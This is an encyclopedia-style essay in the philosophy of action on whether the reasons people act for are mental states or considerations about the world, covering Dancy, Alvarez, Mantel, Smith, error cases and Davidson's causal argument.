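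Dancy approaches this view through his earlier pure cognitivism, which he still prefers to the Humean theory if some mental state has to explain an action. Darwall sets out the part of Dancy's case about what favours an action. People mostly want things for reasons. The traveller wants to catch the flight because her uncle is dying and no later flight would get her there in time. Both facts count in favour of running. Her wanting to catch the flight does not strengthen the case, since it is a response to those facts. Dancy calls a desire held for no reason an urge. If she feels an urge to run but sees nothing in running that the urge responds to, he thinks we can hardly say that it gives her a reason to run.

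A Humean can answer that a desire might move the traveller without favouring anything. Dancy's reply is the one he gave as a pure cognitivist, that her desire is her being moved and so can't be what moves her. That leaves her belief, which at least presents her with something to respond to. But "her belief" can refer either to her believing something or to what she believes, as Alvarez (2018) points out in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*. Alvarez also distinguishes a state of believing from the fact that someone is in that state, so the claim that the traveller's reason is her belief could mean that her reason is what she believes, her state of believing it, or the fact that she is in that state.

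| What "her belief" refers to | What kind of thing it is | Could it favour running? |
|---|---|---|
| Her believing that the flight is leaving | A mental state | No, according to Dancy |
| The fact that she believes it | A fact about her mind | Only in unusual circumstances |
| What she believes, that the flight is leaving | A consideration about the flight | Yes |

Someone accepts psychologism if she says that her reason is her believing something, or the fact that she believes it, but she accepts Dancy's view, perhaps without noticing, if she says that her reason is what she believes.

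### What the agent weighs

One of Dancy's two main arguments is about deliberation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone deliberates about what to do, she weighs considerations about her situation, and only occasionally considerations about her own mind.
2. If she acts on her deliberation, her reasons are the considerations that decided the matter for her.
3. So the reasons for which she acts are considerations about her situation, and only occasionally about her own mind.

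In the airport café, the traveller weighs the fifteen minutes she has left, the distance to the gate and the wet floor. If she begins to doubt whether the flight is leaving, she looks at the departure board rather than examining her own mind. Alvarez regards this as the most telling argument against psychologism, and adds that people mention the same sorts of things when they give their reasons afterwards. This second point also covers action without deliberation, since the traveller would still cite the flight if she had seen the board and run at once.

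An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports the second premise. When we deliberate, we look for reasons that would justify doing one thing or another, and we may later explain what we did by citing the reasons we decided to act on. Dancy describes the same sequence in *Practical Reality*. A person deciding what to do notices, with luck, what makes an action right, and then acts in light of it.

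A defender of psychologism can accept the first premise and reject the second. Someone who wears glasses looks at the departure board and not at her glasses, but an account of how she reads it has to mention them. Perhaps the traveller's beliefs and desires likewise explain her action, even though she doesn't think about them as she decides. Philip Pettit and Smith argued in "Backgrounding Desire" (1990) that desires normally stay in the background of deliberation, and Dancy thinks this is true of both desires and beliefs.

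The comparison shows that her beliefs may belong in a full account of how she came to run, but not that they are the reason for which she runs, any more than the glasses are what she is reading. So the argument from deliberation is strong if "motivating reason" means the reason for which someone acts. But a philosopher who uses the term for whatever state produces the action can accept everything the argument says about deliberation.

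### The normative constraint

Dancy's other argument starts from the platitude that people can act for good reasons. In *Two Ways of Explaining Actions*, Dancy (2004) gives the example of helping someone who is in trouble when nobody else is around. The reason to help her is that she is in trouble and the helper is the only other person there, not that he believes these things. If he can help her for that reason, then it must be possible for his own reason for helping to be the same as the reason to help. Dancy thinks this must be the normal case.

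In *Practical Reality*, he turns the platitude into a test for theories, which he calls the normative constraint. A motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could be among the reasons in favour of the action, because "it must, in this sense, be possible to act for a good reason". The argument against psychologism is then short:

1. A motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could be a reason in favour of the action.
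2. Only something that is or could be the case can be a reason in favour of an action.
3. A mental state is not something that is or could be the case.
4. So a motivating reason is not a mental state.

The third premise may sound odd, but it is compatible with the fact that the traveller certainly has beliefs. Her state of believing is something she is in, and only *that she is in it* can be the case. Similarly, it may be a fact that she has a headache, but the headache itself is something she has, not a fact.

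The constraint rules out only certain kinds of thing as reasons, so people can still act for bad reasons. The corrupt chancellor taxes sugary drinks because the tax will profit her husband's company. That fact doesn't favour the tax, but it is the kind of thing that could favour something, as it would if she were choosing shares for him. The traveller would satisfy the constraint even if she ran because her horoscope advised haste.

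Dancy thinks his opponents' view has an absurd result. Suppose a traveller's flight is leaving, which is an excellent reason to run, and she notices this and runs. On their view, her reason for running can't be the reason there is to run, however well she has judged the situation.

### Facts about one's own mind

The simplest way for a defender of psychologism to avoid the argument is to say that the traveller's reason is the fact that she believes her flight is leaving. Facts can favour actions, so this reason is at least the right kind of thing to meet the constraint.

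It then has to explain how such facts could be good reasons often enough. In a 2003 discussion of Dancy's book, R. Jay Wallace, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia lists among the defenders of psychologism, set out the argument with the premise that normative reasons are typically not psychological states of the people they apply to, which he called plausible. If the same is true of facts about those states, the traveller could act for a good reason only when her own state of mind favours the action. But when she runs for a plane, running is worthwhile because the flight is leaving, and her belief that it is leaving adds nothing.

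"Typically" allows exceptions, and Dancy accepts some. John Hyman described a man who goes to his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are pursuing him. The man's reason is a fact about his mind. If he were acting on what he believes, he would hide or call a lawyer. He sees a doctor because he has noticed his conviction and suspects that something is wrong with him. Alvarez gives the similar examples of someone who believes that light bulbs are spying on her and someone who finds that she wants to kill her parents, each of whom has a reason to see a psychiatrist.

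These people have to step back from their beliefs and desires and treat them as facts to take into account. The traveller could do the same. If she had a history of panicking in airports, the fact that she felt sure she was late might be a reason to sit down and check her ticket instead of running. These exceptions count against the idea that facts about our beliefs are always our reasons, because they show that such facts become our reasons when we step back from our beliefs in this way.

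Darwall thinks there are more exceptions than Dancy allows. Dancy holds that the fact that one desires something, or has a moral conviction, is never itself a reason in favour of acting on it. Darwall imagines a friend who is convinced that abortion is wrong even early in pregnancy, but who is tempted to have one because a child would bring her serious hardship. He disagrees with her but can't persuade her. He thinks he could still reasonably say that if she feels that way, she shouldn't do it. Her conviction would give her a reason in addition to whatever led her to it, because acting against it would compromise her integrity.

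Darwall also gives an example about desire. Parents needn't give weight to the mere fact that their one-year-old doesn't want to eat something healthy. But if they are still trying to make her eat her broccoli when she is middle-aged, she can say that she doesn't want to, and that this is a reason for them to stop. It may also be a reason for her to let herself refuse, since giving in might show a lack of respect for herself as their equal.

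Dancy could reply that the reason in the broccoli case is the daughter's standing as an adult, and that her desire only determines what respecting her requires. But even if Darwall is right, his examples give psychologism little support. He denies that he is conceding anything to the Humean, since on his account a person's desires and convictions have weight because of her dignity. The examples also don't extend to most actions. The daughter takes her not wanting broccoli to favour leaving it on the plate, so she acts in the light of a consideration that happens to be about herself, whereas the traveller doesn't take her belief to favour what she does.

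### What belief contributes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, psychologism is attractive partly because a consideration can't motivate someone who is unaware of it, and partly because anyone who acts for a reason seems to have an end she favours. Dancy has to give belief and desire a role without making them the agent's reason.

Dancy treats belief as an enabling condition. The traveller's belief that the flight is leaving makes it possible for the flight's leaving to be her reason, but the belief is not part of that reason. Similarly, a witness can describe a crash only if she was awake when it happened, but being awake is not part of what she describes.

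A fair objection is that this draws the line wherever Dancy needs it. Which conditions we count as part of an explanation often depends on what we are asking. Suppose a man from the same tour group is still sitting in the café. The flight is leaving for both of them, so its departure can't explain why only the traveller is running. The difference is that she knows it is leaving and he doesn't. Here her state of mind looks like the main part of the explanation, not a background condition.

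Dancy can reply that "Why is she running when he isn't?" and "What is her reason for running?" are different questions. Her knowledge explains why she is running when he isn't, but her reason for running is still the flight. Alvarez develops a reply of this kind by separating motivating from explanatory reasons. In her example, someone goes to a hospital because her father is in intensive care. We could also explain the visit by saying that she knew he was there. A defender of psychologism may claim that the first explanation is short for the second. Alvarez doubts this, and suggests that the knowledge may be only a condition for the fact about the father to explain the visit, or part of what makes the explanation useful to a listener. But her reply does not depend on this doubt. Even if every full explanation of an action had to mention what the agent believed, it would not follow that she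 acted *for* the reason that she believed it.

Alvarez's distinction gives Dancy's side a second defence but somewhat weakens the normative story. If every full explanation has to mention the agent's beliefs, then considerations can be our reasons without being enough to explain what we do. A defender of psychologism like Wallace could accept this and still insist that the explanation is psychological. The consideration explains the action only because the agent takes it to favour acting, and taking it that way is a state of mind.

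In a review of *Thinking about Reasons*, a 2013 collection of essays on Dancy's work, Roessler discusses the explanation "Henry is taking an umbrella because it is raining". On the standard view, a proper explanation would mention Henry's attitudes. Dancy thinks it is enough to give Henry's reason, that it is raining. According to Constantine Sandis, both sides wrongly suppose that Henry's reason must itself explain what he does. He holds that we explain Henry's action *by citing* his reason, which implies that he took the rain to count in favour of an umbrella and acted accordingly. On this account, the rain is Henry's reason, and what explains his behaviour is that he treated it as one. Sandis keeps Dancy's claim about what reasons are, but gives up the claim that they explain actions.

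### Mantel's alternative to identity

Dancy assumes that when someone acts for a good reason, the reason that moves her is the same as the reason that favours the action. Mantel (2014), in *No reason for identity*, calls this the Identity Thesis. It goes back at least to Bernard Williams, who argued in 1979 that if something can be a reason for action, it could be someone's reason on a particular occasion and would then figure in an explanation of what she did. Many philosophers treat the thesis as a truism. Mantel thinks there are no convincing arguments for it, whether a motivating reason is understood as a consideration the agent deliberates from or as what explains her action.

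She proposes that a motivating reason *represents* the normative reason. The traveller's motivating reason would be her representation of the situation, and the normative reason to run would be the situation itself. If her representation is correct, the two correspond. A driver can reach the right town by following an accurate map, even though the map isn't the town. Similarly, perhaps a person can act for a good reason even though nothing in her mind is that reason.

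The Stanford Encyclopedia finds this reply ambiguous. If it means that motivating reasons are the *contents* of mental states, it allows that people can act for good reasons, but it does not defend psychologism, because the content of the traveller's belief, that her flight is leaving, is not a mental state. If it means that a mental state with the right content is itself a good reason for acting, it seems to assert what Dancy denies without answering his argument.

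In her later book *Determined by Reasons* (2018), Mantel takes motivating reasons to be contents. According to Littlejohn's review, her main argument is that motivating reasons are more finely divided than facts. For example, Agnes pours some liquid into a pot because it is water. If she isn't sure that water is H2O, telling her that the liquid is H2O might make her hesitate. "That it is water" and "that it is H2O" therefore seem to be different motivating reasons, but only one fact about the liquid corresponds to both. If so, a motivating reason can't be identical with the fact that favours pouring.

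Littlejohn is wary of drawing conclusions about what reasons are from how such sentences sound. In the comics, Perry White is safe because Clark Kent is Superman. It sounds wrong to say that he is safe because Clark Kent is Clark Kent, although Clark Kent and Superman are the same man. Nobody infers from this that a thought keeps Perry White safe. Explanations seem to depend on how we describe things even when nobody's mind is involved, so the difference between "water" and "H2O" doesn't show that Agnes's reason is mental.

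Mantel also has to say what it is to act for a good reason if identity isn't required. Littlejohn uses the example of Agnes buttering toast because she promised to make breakfast. On Mantel's account, she acts for that reason if the promise is a reason to butter the toast, she believes that she made it, and her action shows a competence with reasons of that kind. This competence involves forming accurate beliefs about such matters, being moved to do what they favour, and carrying it out. Someone who butters toast in his sleep after promising to make breakfast does what the promise favours, but shows no such competence.

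The traveller meets these conditions too. She reads the board correctly, is moved to do what the departure favours, and runs. Mantel can therefore agree that people act for good reasons while rejecting the first premise of Dancy's argument from the normative constraint. The platitude doesn't require the reason in the agent's thinking to be the same thing as the reason in the world.

There is a quick argument on Dancy's side, however. If the traveller acts for the reason that her flight is leaving, then the reason for which she acts is that her flight is leaving. A reason for which someone acts is a motivating reason. So her motivating reason is the very reason that favours running. Mantel has to deny that the phrase "the reason that her flight is leaving" refers to the same thing when we describe what moves the traveller as when we describe what favours running. Her case for this depends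 heavily on her argument about Agnes and the liquid, which Littlejohn gives us some reason to distrust.

If Mantel's argument works, it weakens the normative constraint but does not affect the argument from deliberation. Agnes thinks about the promise, not about her memory of it. On Mantel's view, what moves Agnes is a premise in her reasoning, which is much closer to Dancy's view than to the view that her reason is a mental state.

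### Smith on what makes something an action

Smith replied to Dancy by returning to the constitutive claim that an event is an action only if a desire and a means-end belief explain it. He reads *Practical Reality* as an attempt to undermine both this claim and the broader claim that every action must be explained by some psychological state.

The normative story does worse than the Humean theory as an account of what all actions have in common. Smith's hungry cat doesn't take anything to justify her meowing, and Davidson's paint drinker never thought drinking paint was a good idea. If both are actions, then an action need not be done in the light of a consideration. It is much harder to find someone who acts in the light of a consideration but has no goal. The traveller who runs because her flight is leaving, for example, is trying to get on it.

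These cases challenge Dancy's view because he begins *Practical Reality* with the claim that "intentional, deliberate, purposeful action is always done for a reason". He could say that the paint drinker must see something in favor of drinking paint, if only that it would satisfy his curiosity. He could also give up the claim, as Alvarez has done elsewhere, and say that considerations explain most human actions but not all.

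Mantel points to another way out by distinguishing two demands one might make of a motivating reason. The weaker is that it figure in an explanation that is *enough* to mark an event as an action. The stronger, which she attributes to Smith, is that it figure in an explanation that every action *must* have. Dancy's considerations can meet the weaker demand, since anything the traveller does in the light of the flight's leaving is an action. It would take a further argument to show that the traveller's reason for running must also be something she has in common with the cat.

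Smith has never claimed that people deliberate about their own desires. In the introduction to *Ethics and the A Priori*, he says that his reason for tapping his laptop's keys is that collections of essays require an introduction, which is the sort of thing Dancy would count as his reason. Smith calls such considerations normative reasons, and takes them to be propositions whose truth would justify an action. In *The Moral Problem*, he also allowed that we can explain an action in two ways, by the desire and belief behind it or by a pattern of rational deliberation that did or could have produced it. The second is close to the normative story. Smith can therefore accept nearly everything Dancy says about the traveller's reasons. Dancy agrees that nobody acts without a desire, so he can accept most of what Smith says about her psychology.

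They still disagree about which kind of explanation makes her action intelligible. According to Roessler, Smith thinks we make sense of what people do by seeing them as exercising a capacity to conform to a norm of instrumental rationality, which requires, roughly, that they take the means to their ends. Roessler considers someone who goes to the cinema because it will be fun. The norm may help to explain why she leaves the house once she has decided to go, but it does little to make her decision intelligible. Even when she leaves the house, the point of leaving, for her, is the pleasure she expects, not the good order of her attitudes.

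The same is true of the traveller. An observer could note that her running fits her ends and beliefs without seeing why anyone would bother. He learns why when she tells him about the flight and her uncle. But an explanation that relies only on her ends and beliefs works equally well if she has misread the board. Dancy (2011), in *Acting in Ignorance*, maintains that the normative story works in that case too, since she could run for the reason that her flight is leaving even if it isn't.

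## Acting on a false belief

Suppose now that the traveller has misread her watch. Her flight leaves in an hour, so she has time to walk to the gate. She still runs, and if another passenger asks why, she answers as before that her flight is about to leave. Philosophers call this an error case, because the consideration she acts on is false. Error cases are the main difficulty for anyone who thinks, as Dancy does, that our reasons are considerations. The traveller seems to be running for a reason, but it is hard to see how that reason could be a departure that isn't about to happen.

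A defender of psychologism can turn this difficulty into an argument:

1. The flight is not about to leave, so its being about to leave cannot explain why she is running.
2. Her believing that it is about to leave can explain why she is running.
3. If she had been right about the time, the same kind of explanation would have applied.
4. So her believing it explains her running whether she is right or wrong.
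5. Her reason for running is whatever explains her running in this way.
6. So her reason, whether she is right or wrong, is her believing that the flight is about to leave.

The third step extends the argument from mistaken agents to everyone else. Bernard Williams accepted something like it in his 1979 essay, where he held that whether an agent's belief is true or false cannot alter the form of explanation that suits her action. Phillips (2021), in *From the agent's point of view*, supports the step with Davidson's example of the stepped-on toes. Suppose I step on your toes because I think you stepped on mine. Perhaps you did, and I know it. Perhaps a small child I hadn't noticed did it instead. Or perhaps you stepped on one of my feet without my feeling it, and I blame you only because the child stepped on the other. In all three cases, my belief explains my action and shows equally well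 what point I saw in it.

Opponents of the argument disagree about which step to reject.

| Reply | Step it rejects | Her reason if the flight is about to leave | Her reason if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factive explanation | 1 | That it is about to leave | That it is about to leave |
| Propositionalism | Usually 5 | A true proposition | The same proposition, now false |
| Factualism with apparent reasons | 5 | A fact about the flight | None, only an apparent reason |
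| Disjunctivism | 3 | A fact about the flight | What she believes or, in some versions, her believing it |

### Explanations that cite something false

Most explanations are factive, meaning they can be correct only if what they cite is true. Rain can't explain why a road is wet if it hasn't rained. Dancy rejects the first step by exempting explanations that give an agent's reason. He thinks the traveller's answer to the other passenger correctly gives her reason, even though she is wrong about the flight.

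People who know about her mistake would normally say that she is running because she *believes* her flight is about to leave. In *Practical Reality*, Dancy suggests reading this as "She is running because, as she believes, her flight is about to leave". On this reading, the words "as she believes" are a comment on the explanation, not part of it. A speaker adds them to avoid endorsing the traveller's belief about the time. Leaving them out might mislead a listener, but it would not remove any of the explanation.

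Dancy can therefore accept the third step. The traveller's reason is the same whether or not she has read her watch correctly, which is how it seems to her. But the paraphrase is awkward. Someone who says "The train is late, as you know" is committed to the train's being late. "As she believes" tends to commit the speaker in the same way, so it may suggest that the flight really is leaving.

A more serious problem is that "because" seems to be factive. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, considers the sentence "She's giving him the money because he needs it, although he doesn't". It sounds paradoxical, rather like G. E. Moore's famous example, "It's raining, but I don't believe it". But Moore's sentence is odd only in the first person and present tense, and "It was raining, but she didn't believe it" sounds fine. The sentence about the money is odd in the third person,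 and it stays odd in the past tense, though perhaps less so. Alvarez attributes this to the meaning of "because" and rejects as untenable the idea that an explanation can cite something false.

Phillips notes that Dancy's claim is about the phrase "for the reason that", not "because". Dancy might also point out that we often give a person's reason by citing something that never comes about. In *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, Fogal gives the example of Rachel, whose reason for going into law is to make money. That can be true even if she never makes any. Similarly, the traveller is running to catch her flight, even if the airline is about to cancel it. But catching the flight is her goal, whereas she believes it is already true that the flight is about to leave. Fogal thinks that statements giving a person's reason in a "that" clause are normally factive, though he allows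 exceptions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy thinks that reasons must be ways the world is, so he denies that they are propositions, which only represent the way the world is. When the traveller is mistaken, the world is not the way she takes it to be, so Dancy explains her action by something that is not the case. Nothing of that sort could be a cause, so he can't agree with Davidson that explanations by reasons are causal.

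### False propositions as reasons

Propositionalists avoid this last difficulty. They take reasons to be propositions, which are the things people believe or doubt, such as that a flight is about to leave. A proposition can be false, so the traveller's mistake doesn't deprive her of a reason. Propositionalists also need not claim that a falsehood explains anything. In *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, Singh defends the view that a proposition is someone's reason for an action if she represents it as a normative reason for the action, and her representing it that way explains, in the right way, why she acts. On this view, the traveller's state of mind explains why she runs, but her reason is the content of that state, so Singh can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth.

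Singh argues for this by distinguishing two ways of acting for a reason that isn't a good one. Koah meets a mountain lion on a hike and decides to fight it because he knows that mountain lions are dangerous, but the danger doesn't favour fighting it. Alice takes an allergy medication because she wrongly believes that she is having an allergic reaction, which would favour taking the medication if she were having one. Each of them seems to act for a reason. If only facts could be reasons, Koah would have one and Alice would not, although her action makes more sense than his.

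In the best-known objection, Peter Unger (1975) argued that nobody can consistently assert "His reason was that the store was going to close, but it wasn't." If he is right, a false proposition can't be anyone's reason. The sentence does sound wrong, and propositionalists have to explain why. They might say that a speaker who gives someone's reason without qualification normally suggests that she believes it too, and that Unger's speaker then takes this back. But speakers can usually take back such suggestions without sounding wrong, as in "Some of the passengers were late, and in fact all of them were."

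It isn't clear how much weight to give the sentence. "Her reason was that her flight was about to leave, but she had misread her watch" sounds less strange, though it means nearly the same thing. Fogal warns more generally against treating what we can comfortably say about a person's reasons as a guide to what makes sense of her action. Unger's example shows that propositionalists depart from ordinary ways of talking, but those who deny that Alice acted for a reason also do so, in a different way.

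Propositionalism may face a further problem when the traveller is right about the flight. Dancy's normative constraint requires her reason to be the kind of thing that could favour running. If facts are true propositions, as many philosophers hold, there is no problem. But Dancy and Mantel distinguish the two, and if they are right, a proposition could at best correspond to the reason for running.

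### Apparent reasons

Alvarez is a factualist, meaning she holds that all reasons are facts, so she can't say that the traveller's reason is something false. She argues that a mistaken agent is still moved by what she believes, not by her believing it. In her main example, someone gives a cousin money because he says he needs it for his rent, when he really wants to buy a plasma television. On finding out, the giver learns that something untrue had moved her to pay, namely that he needed the money. Her believing that he needed it can't be the untrue thing that moved her, because it was true that she believed it.

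Alvarez calls what moved the payer an apparent reason, which is not a kind of reason. The fact that the payer believed her cousin needed the money explains the payment. Likewise, the traveller is moved by the apparent reason that her flight is about to leave. The fact that she believes this explains her running, but she has no motivating reason. Alvarez thus keeps explanation factive and rejects the fifth step.

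Alvarez also explains why we mention people's beliefs so often. "She left because she believed that the concert had finished" suggests that it hadn't, though the sentence could be true either way. "She left because she knew that the concert had finished" implies that it had. A speaker's choice of verb can show whether the speaker thinks the concert had finished and how well informed she takes the other person to be. According to Alvarez, what moved the person to leave is the same whichever verb is used.

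Shakespeare's Othello is a standard example of how a motivating reason can differ from an explanatory reason. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful, though she is innocent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he deliberates about Desdemona and not about his own mind, so the consideration he acts on is that she is unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing. That fact is a truth about Othello, so it can't be the same reason as the false claim about Desdemona that he acts on. Anyone who accepts the fifth step has to say that Othello acts for a reason about his own mind that plays no part in his thinking.

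Othello makes two mistakes. He falsely believes that Desdemona is unfaithful, and he treats infidelity as a reason to kill her, which it would not be even if she were guilty. Only the first mistake separates the reason he acts on from the reason that explains his action. If she had been unfaithful and he had known it, her infidelity could have been both, though it still would not have justified killing her.

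The obvious problem with Alvarez's view is that it implies neither Othello nor the traveller acts for a reason. In *Kinds of Reasons* (2010), Alvarez tried to make this sound natural with the example of stabbing a man because one dislikes his shoes. We might well say that this is no reason to stab him, rather than a bad reason. Singh replies that we mean there is no *normative* reason to do it, which leaves open whether the attacker has a motivating reason. The example also leads to too strong a conclusion. The attacker really does dislike the shoes, so if he acts for no reason, then Koah also acts for no reason, and nobody ever acts for a bad reason.

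Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, raises a related objection. Ann has told Sam to meet her at a café on Beech Street and then realises that the café is somewhere else. She still expects him to head for Beech Street, because she sees that he has a reason to go there. Hornsby contrasts Sam with a bridge that collapses because of a structural flaw. The flaw is a reason why the bridge collapsed, but the bridge had no reason to collapse. She also contrasts him with a man who blushes because he believes a woman has noticed him. His belief explains the blush, but he had no reason to blush. If Sam's belief were only a reason why he is walking to Beech Street, his walk would seem no different from the blush.

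However, Alvarez can explain the difference. Sam takes Ann's being on Beech Street to favour going there, while the man who blushes does not take anything to favour blushing. Alvarez accepts that both Sam and the traveller act in the light of something, and only refuses to call it a reason, as Singh does. Some philosophers think this part of the disagreement is merely verbal.

Singh uses another example to argue that more is at stake. Rodrigo knows that his aunt's flight is due to land at five, and concludes from this that she will be ready to be picked up at about half past. A few seconds later the airline changes the arrival time to six, but Rodrigo doesn't see the announcement. A factualist has to say that he had a reason for his belief and then lost that reason, although nothing changed in his mind. Singh finds this implausible because he thinks two people whose minds are the same on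 the inside must have the same motivating reasons.

A factualist can answer that being a reason may depend partly on the world. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies abroad, even if she has not yet heard the news. Singh himself allows that whether a motivating reason is also a *normative* reason can change without any change in the agent's mind. Alvarez can say that whether what moves Rodrigo counts as a reason at all can change in the same way, even though what moves him stays the same.

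### Different explanations for the right and the mistaken

Disjunctivists reject the third step. They think that if the traveller knows her flight is leaving, its departure explains her running in a way that no mere belief could. If she is wrong, she is running because she merely believes that it is leaving. The name comes from a view about perception that McDowell defended. On that view, when someone seems to see that it is raining, either she sees that it is or it merely appears to her to be raining, and the first case is not just the second plus actual rain. Hornsby holds a similar view about action. On her view, someone who acts because she believes something either acts because it is so, which requires her to know it, or acts because she merely believes it.

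It doesn't follow that a mistaken person's reason is her state of mind. Hornsby describes a woman who calls the police because she believes that someone is constantly following her. Her reason, as she would say herself, is that someone is following her. In *A Defence of Anti-Psychologism About Reasons*, Beldan (2013) holds instead that an agent's reasons are psychological when she is mistaken but not when she acts on true beliefs. On this view, the airline's announcement would replace Rodrigo's reason, a fact about a flight, with a state of his mind, without his being aware of it. That is harder to accept than the claim that what moves him has stopped being a reason.

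Phillips argues that a general principle about explanation poses a problem for disjunctivists. Suppose a 2007 Peugeot 206 hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. Saying that a car hit her explains the injury better than giving the model and year, because that model has no special power to break legs. The principle, which Phillips takes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is that a condition is too strong to be relevant to an outcome if a weaker but no less natural condition would have been enough. A natural condition is, roughly, one that is fundamental and not an arbitrary combination of others.

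Suppose a traveller runs because she knows her flight is leaving. On the usual view, knowing this requires believing it and more besides. But she would still have run if she had believed it without knowing it, so the fact that she knew it seems irrelevant to why she ran. Her belief is also enough to make running sensible from her point of view.

Disjunctivists can't easily give up the principle, because it helps them against philosophers who think that only a person's inner condition can explain her behaviour. Many different inner conditions could underlie the belief that a certain market sells cows, and someone who wanted a cow would go there whichever one she was in. The belief therefore explains her trip better than the inner condition does, even though the belief involves a relation to the world outside her.

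Phillips thinks disjunctivists might still avoid this problem by arguing that knowledge is more natural than belief. The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggests that believing something is, roughly, treating it as if one knew it. If we have to explain belief in terms of knowledge, belief may not be natural enough to displace knowledge. But this argument would require a successful theory that explains belief in this way, and such theories are controversial.

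McDowell and Roessler argue instead that rational agents have a capacity to respond to facts. On their view, a mistaken agent exercises this capacity defectively, and we can understand the defective exercise only by comparing it with a successful one. But Mantel separates the capacity to form true beliefs from the capacity to be moved by them. The traveller misread her watch, but once she believed that she had fifteen minutes, she responded exactly as she should have. When we explain her running, we are explaining this response.

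Roessler also argues that we couldn't understand people acting on beliefs unless we already understood them acting on good reasons. This is partly right, because to see why the traveller's false belief makes it sensible to run, we have to know that if the flight were about to leave, that would favour running. But as Phillips points out, this only requires us to understand how facts can favour actions. Disjunctivists need the further claim that we must understand how someone acts *in response to* such a fact before we can understand how someone acts on a belief.

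### Being right by luck

Suppose the traveller has misread her watch, but the airline has moved her flight to an earlier time without telling her, so it really is leaving in fifteen minutes. Her belief is now true, but it still seems wrong to say that she is running *because* the flight is about to leave, since the new time had nothing to do with her setting off.

Hyman has argued from cases like this that a person can act in the light of a fact only if she knows it. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is a man who bets heavily on a horse called Pegasus to win the Grand National because he has a hunch that it will. Even if Pegasus wins, the man was just lucky, and the fact that it would win didn't guide him. Having evidence doesn't always rule out luck. Someone may leave for an appointment because a clock shows five, without realising that it has stopped.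 If it happens to be five, his belief is true and justified, but he too is right by luck. Phillips gives the example of Liz, who goes to Hereford to buy a Jersey cow. A friend told her that the market in Hertford had Jerseys, and she later confused the two towns. There are in fact Jerseys at Hereford, but they are not why she is going there.

A knowledge requirement would explain what is missing in all these cases, and Unger, Williamson, Hornsby and McDowell all hold some version of it. It makes Alvarez's view harder to accept. Alvarez accepts that if Hyman is right, a motivating reason must be something the agent knows. The man who trusts the stopped clock would then have no reason for leaving, although it is five o'clock and he is justified in thinking so. For disjunctivists, the important division would be between people who know and people who don't, so the lucky traveller would belong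 with the mistaken one. Propositionalists can say that all these people have reasons, since believing a proposition is enough to act on it. But they still have to explain how responding to a fact differs from having a belief that merely happens to match it.

Dustin Locke argued in 2015 that knowledge is too much to require. He uses a well-known example in which a man driving through countryside full of barn façades happens to be looking at the one real barn. Many philosophers think he doesn't know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. Yet Locke says that if the man drives towards it, the fact that it is a barn may well be guiding him.

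The example works only if the driver lacks knowledge, which some philosophers deny. But if we grant this, Locke seems right. The driver can see the barn and steers by it, whereas the stopped clock gives no information about the time, and what Liz heard was about a different market. Perhaps a fact can guide an agent if it helps to produce the agent's belief in a suitable way, even if the agent could easily have been wrong. This condition would need adjusting for facts about the future. A departure fifteen minutes from now can't have produced the traveller's belief, but the airline's timetable can have led both to the departure and, if she read it correctly, to her belief.

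## Whether citing considerations competes with citing causes

If the airline's timetable has to help produce the traveller's belief before the departure can guide her, then being guided by a consideration looks causal. Dancy denies that we explain an action causally when we cite the considerations the agent acted on. Davidson held that explanations by reasons must be causal, and his argument made this the standard view. Scott Sehon, who opposes it, calls it "a central dogma" (quoted in Queloz 2018).

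### Mowing the lawn for one of two reasons

Davidson noticed that people often have more reasons for an action than they act on. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Al wants to mow his lawn this week, and this morning suits his schedule. He also wants revenge on a neighbour who woke him by mowing at dawn, and he believes that mowing this morning would get it. Either reason would make sense of his mowing, but suppose he mows only because the time is convenient. He still wants revenge and believes he is getting it, so the question is what makes convenience, and not revenge, his reason for mowing.

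Davidson answered that Al's desire and belief about his schedule cause him to mow, while his desire and belief about the neighbour don't. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, reads the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Something has to turn "Al mowed and he wanted to fit it into his week" into "Al mowed *because* he wanted to fit it into his week". Davidson could see no better candidate than causation, so his opponents have to find one.

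Davidson's claim is weaker than it may sound. Kietzmann compares it to saying that a sugar cube dissolved in coffee because it was soluble. This is a causal explanation, although it states no exact law. Davidson thought of a pro attitude as a similar disposition. It explains what someone does when something triggers it, such as her coming to believe that the moment has arrived. He held that the events must fall under a strict law when we describe them in physical terms, but we can explain why Al is mowing without knowing that law.

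Löhrer objects that this guarantees only that Al's mowing has some physical cause, and doesn't help us find out which reason he acted on, since we can't observe the chain of events from his brain to the mower. But Davidson asked what makes one of Al's reasons the one he acted on, not how we can tell. A doctor may be unable to tell which of two viruses gave a patient a fever, even though one of them did. Löhrer anticipates this reply, and he and Sehon answer that neither side then has an advantage, because an opponent of Davidson can say that what makes convenience the reason Al acted on is simply that he directed his mowing at it.

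### Answers without causes

Dancy's answer in *Practical Reality* is similar. He holds that Al's reason differs from the one he didn't act on only in being the consideration in whose light he acted, and that this is not a difference in causal role. Everyone can agree that Al acted in the light of one consideration and not the other, but saying so doesn't explain much. Al took both to favour mowing, and we wanted to know what it is to act in the light of only one. Dancy can reply that explanation has to stop somewhere and that Davidson's stops at causation. But if convenience caused Al to mow, we can see why he would probably have mown even if the neighbour had been away on holiday. Dancy has to accept such facts about Al without explaining them.

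Carl Ginet looks instead to the intention that accompanies the action. As Capraru describes his view in *Why are people often rational?*, Al mows for convenience if he intends his mowing to get the job done at a convenient time, whether or not the intention causes him to mow. Kietzmann finds a related answer in Anscombe, who thought that people know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without having to observe themselves. Al's reason would then be the one that is part of this knowledge.

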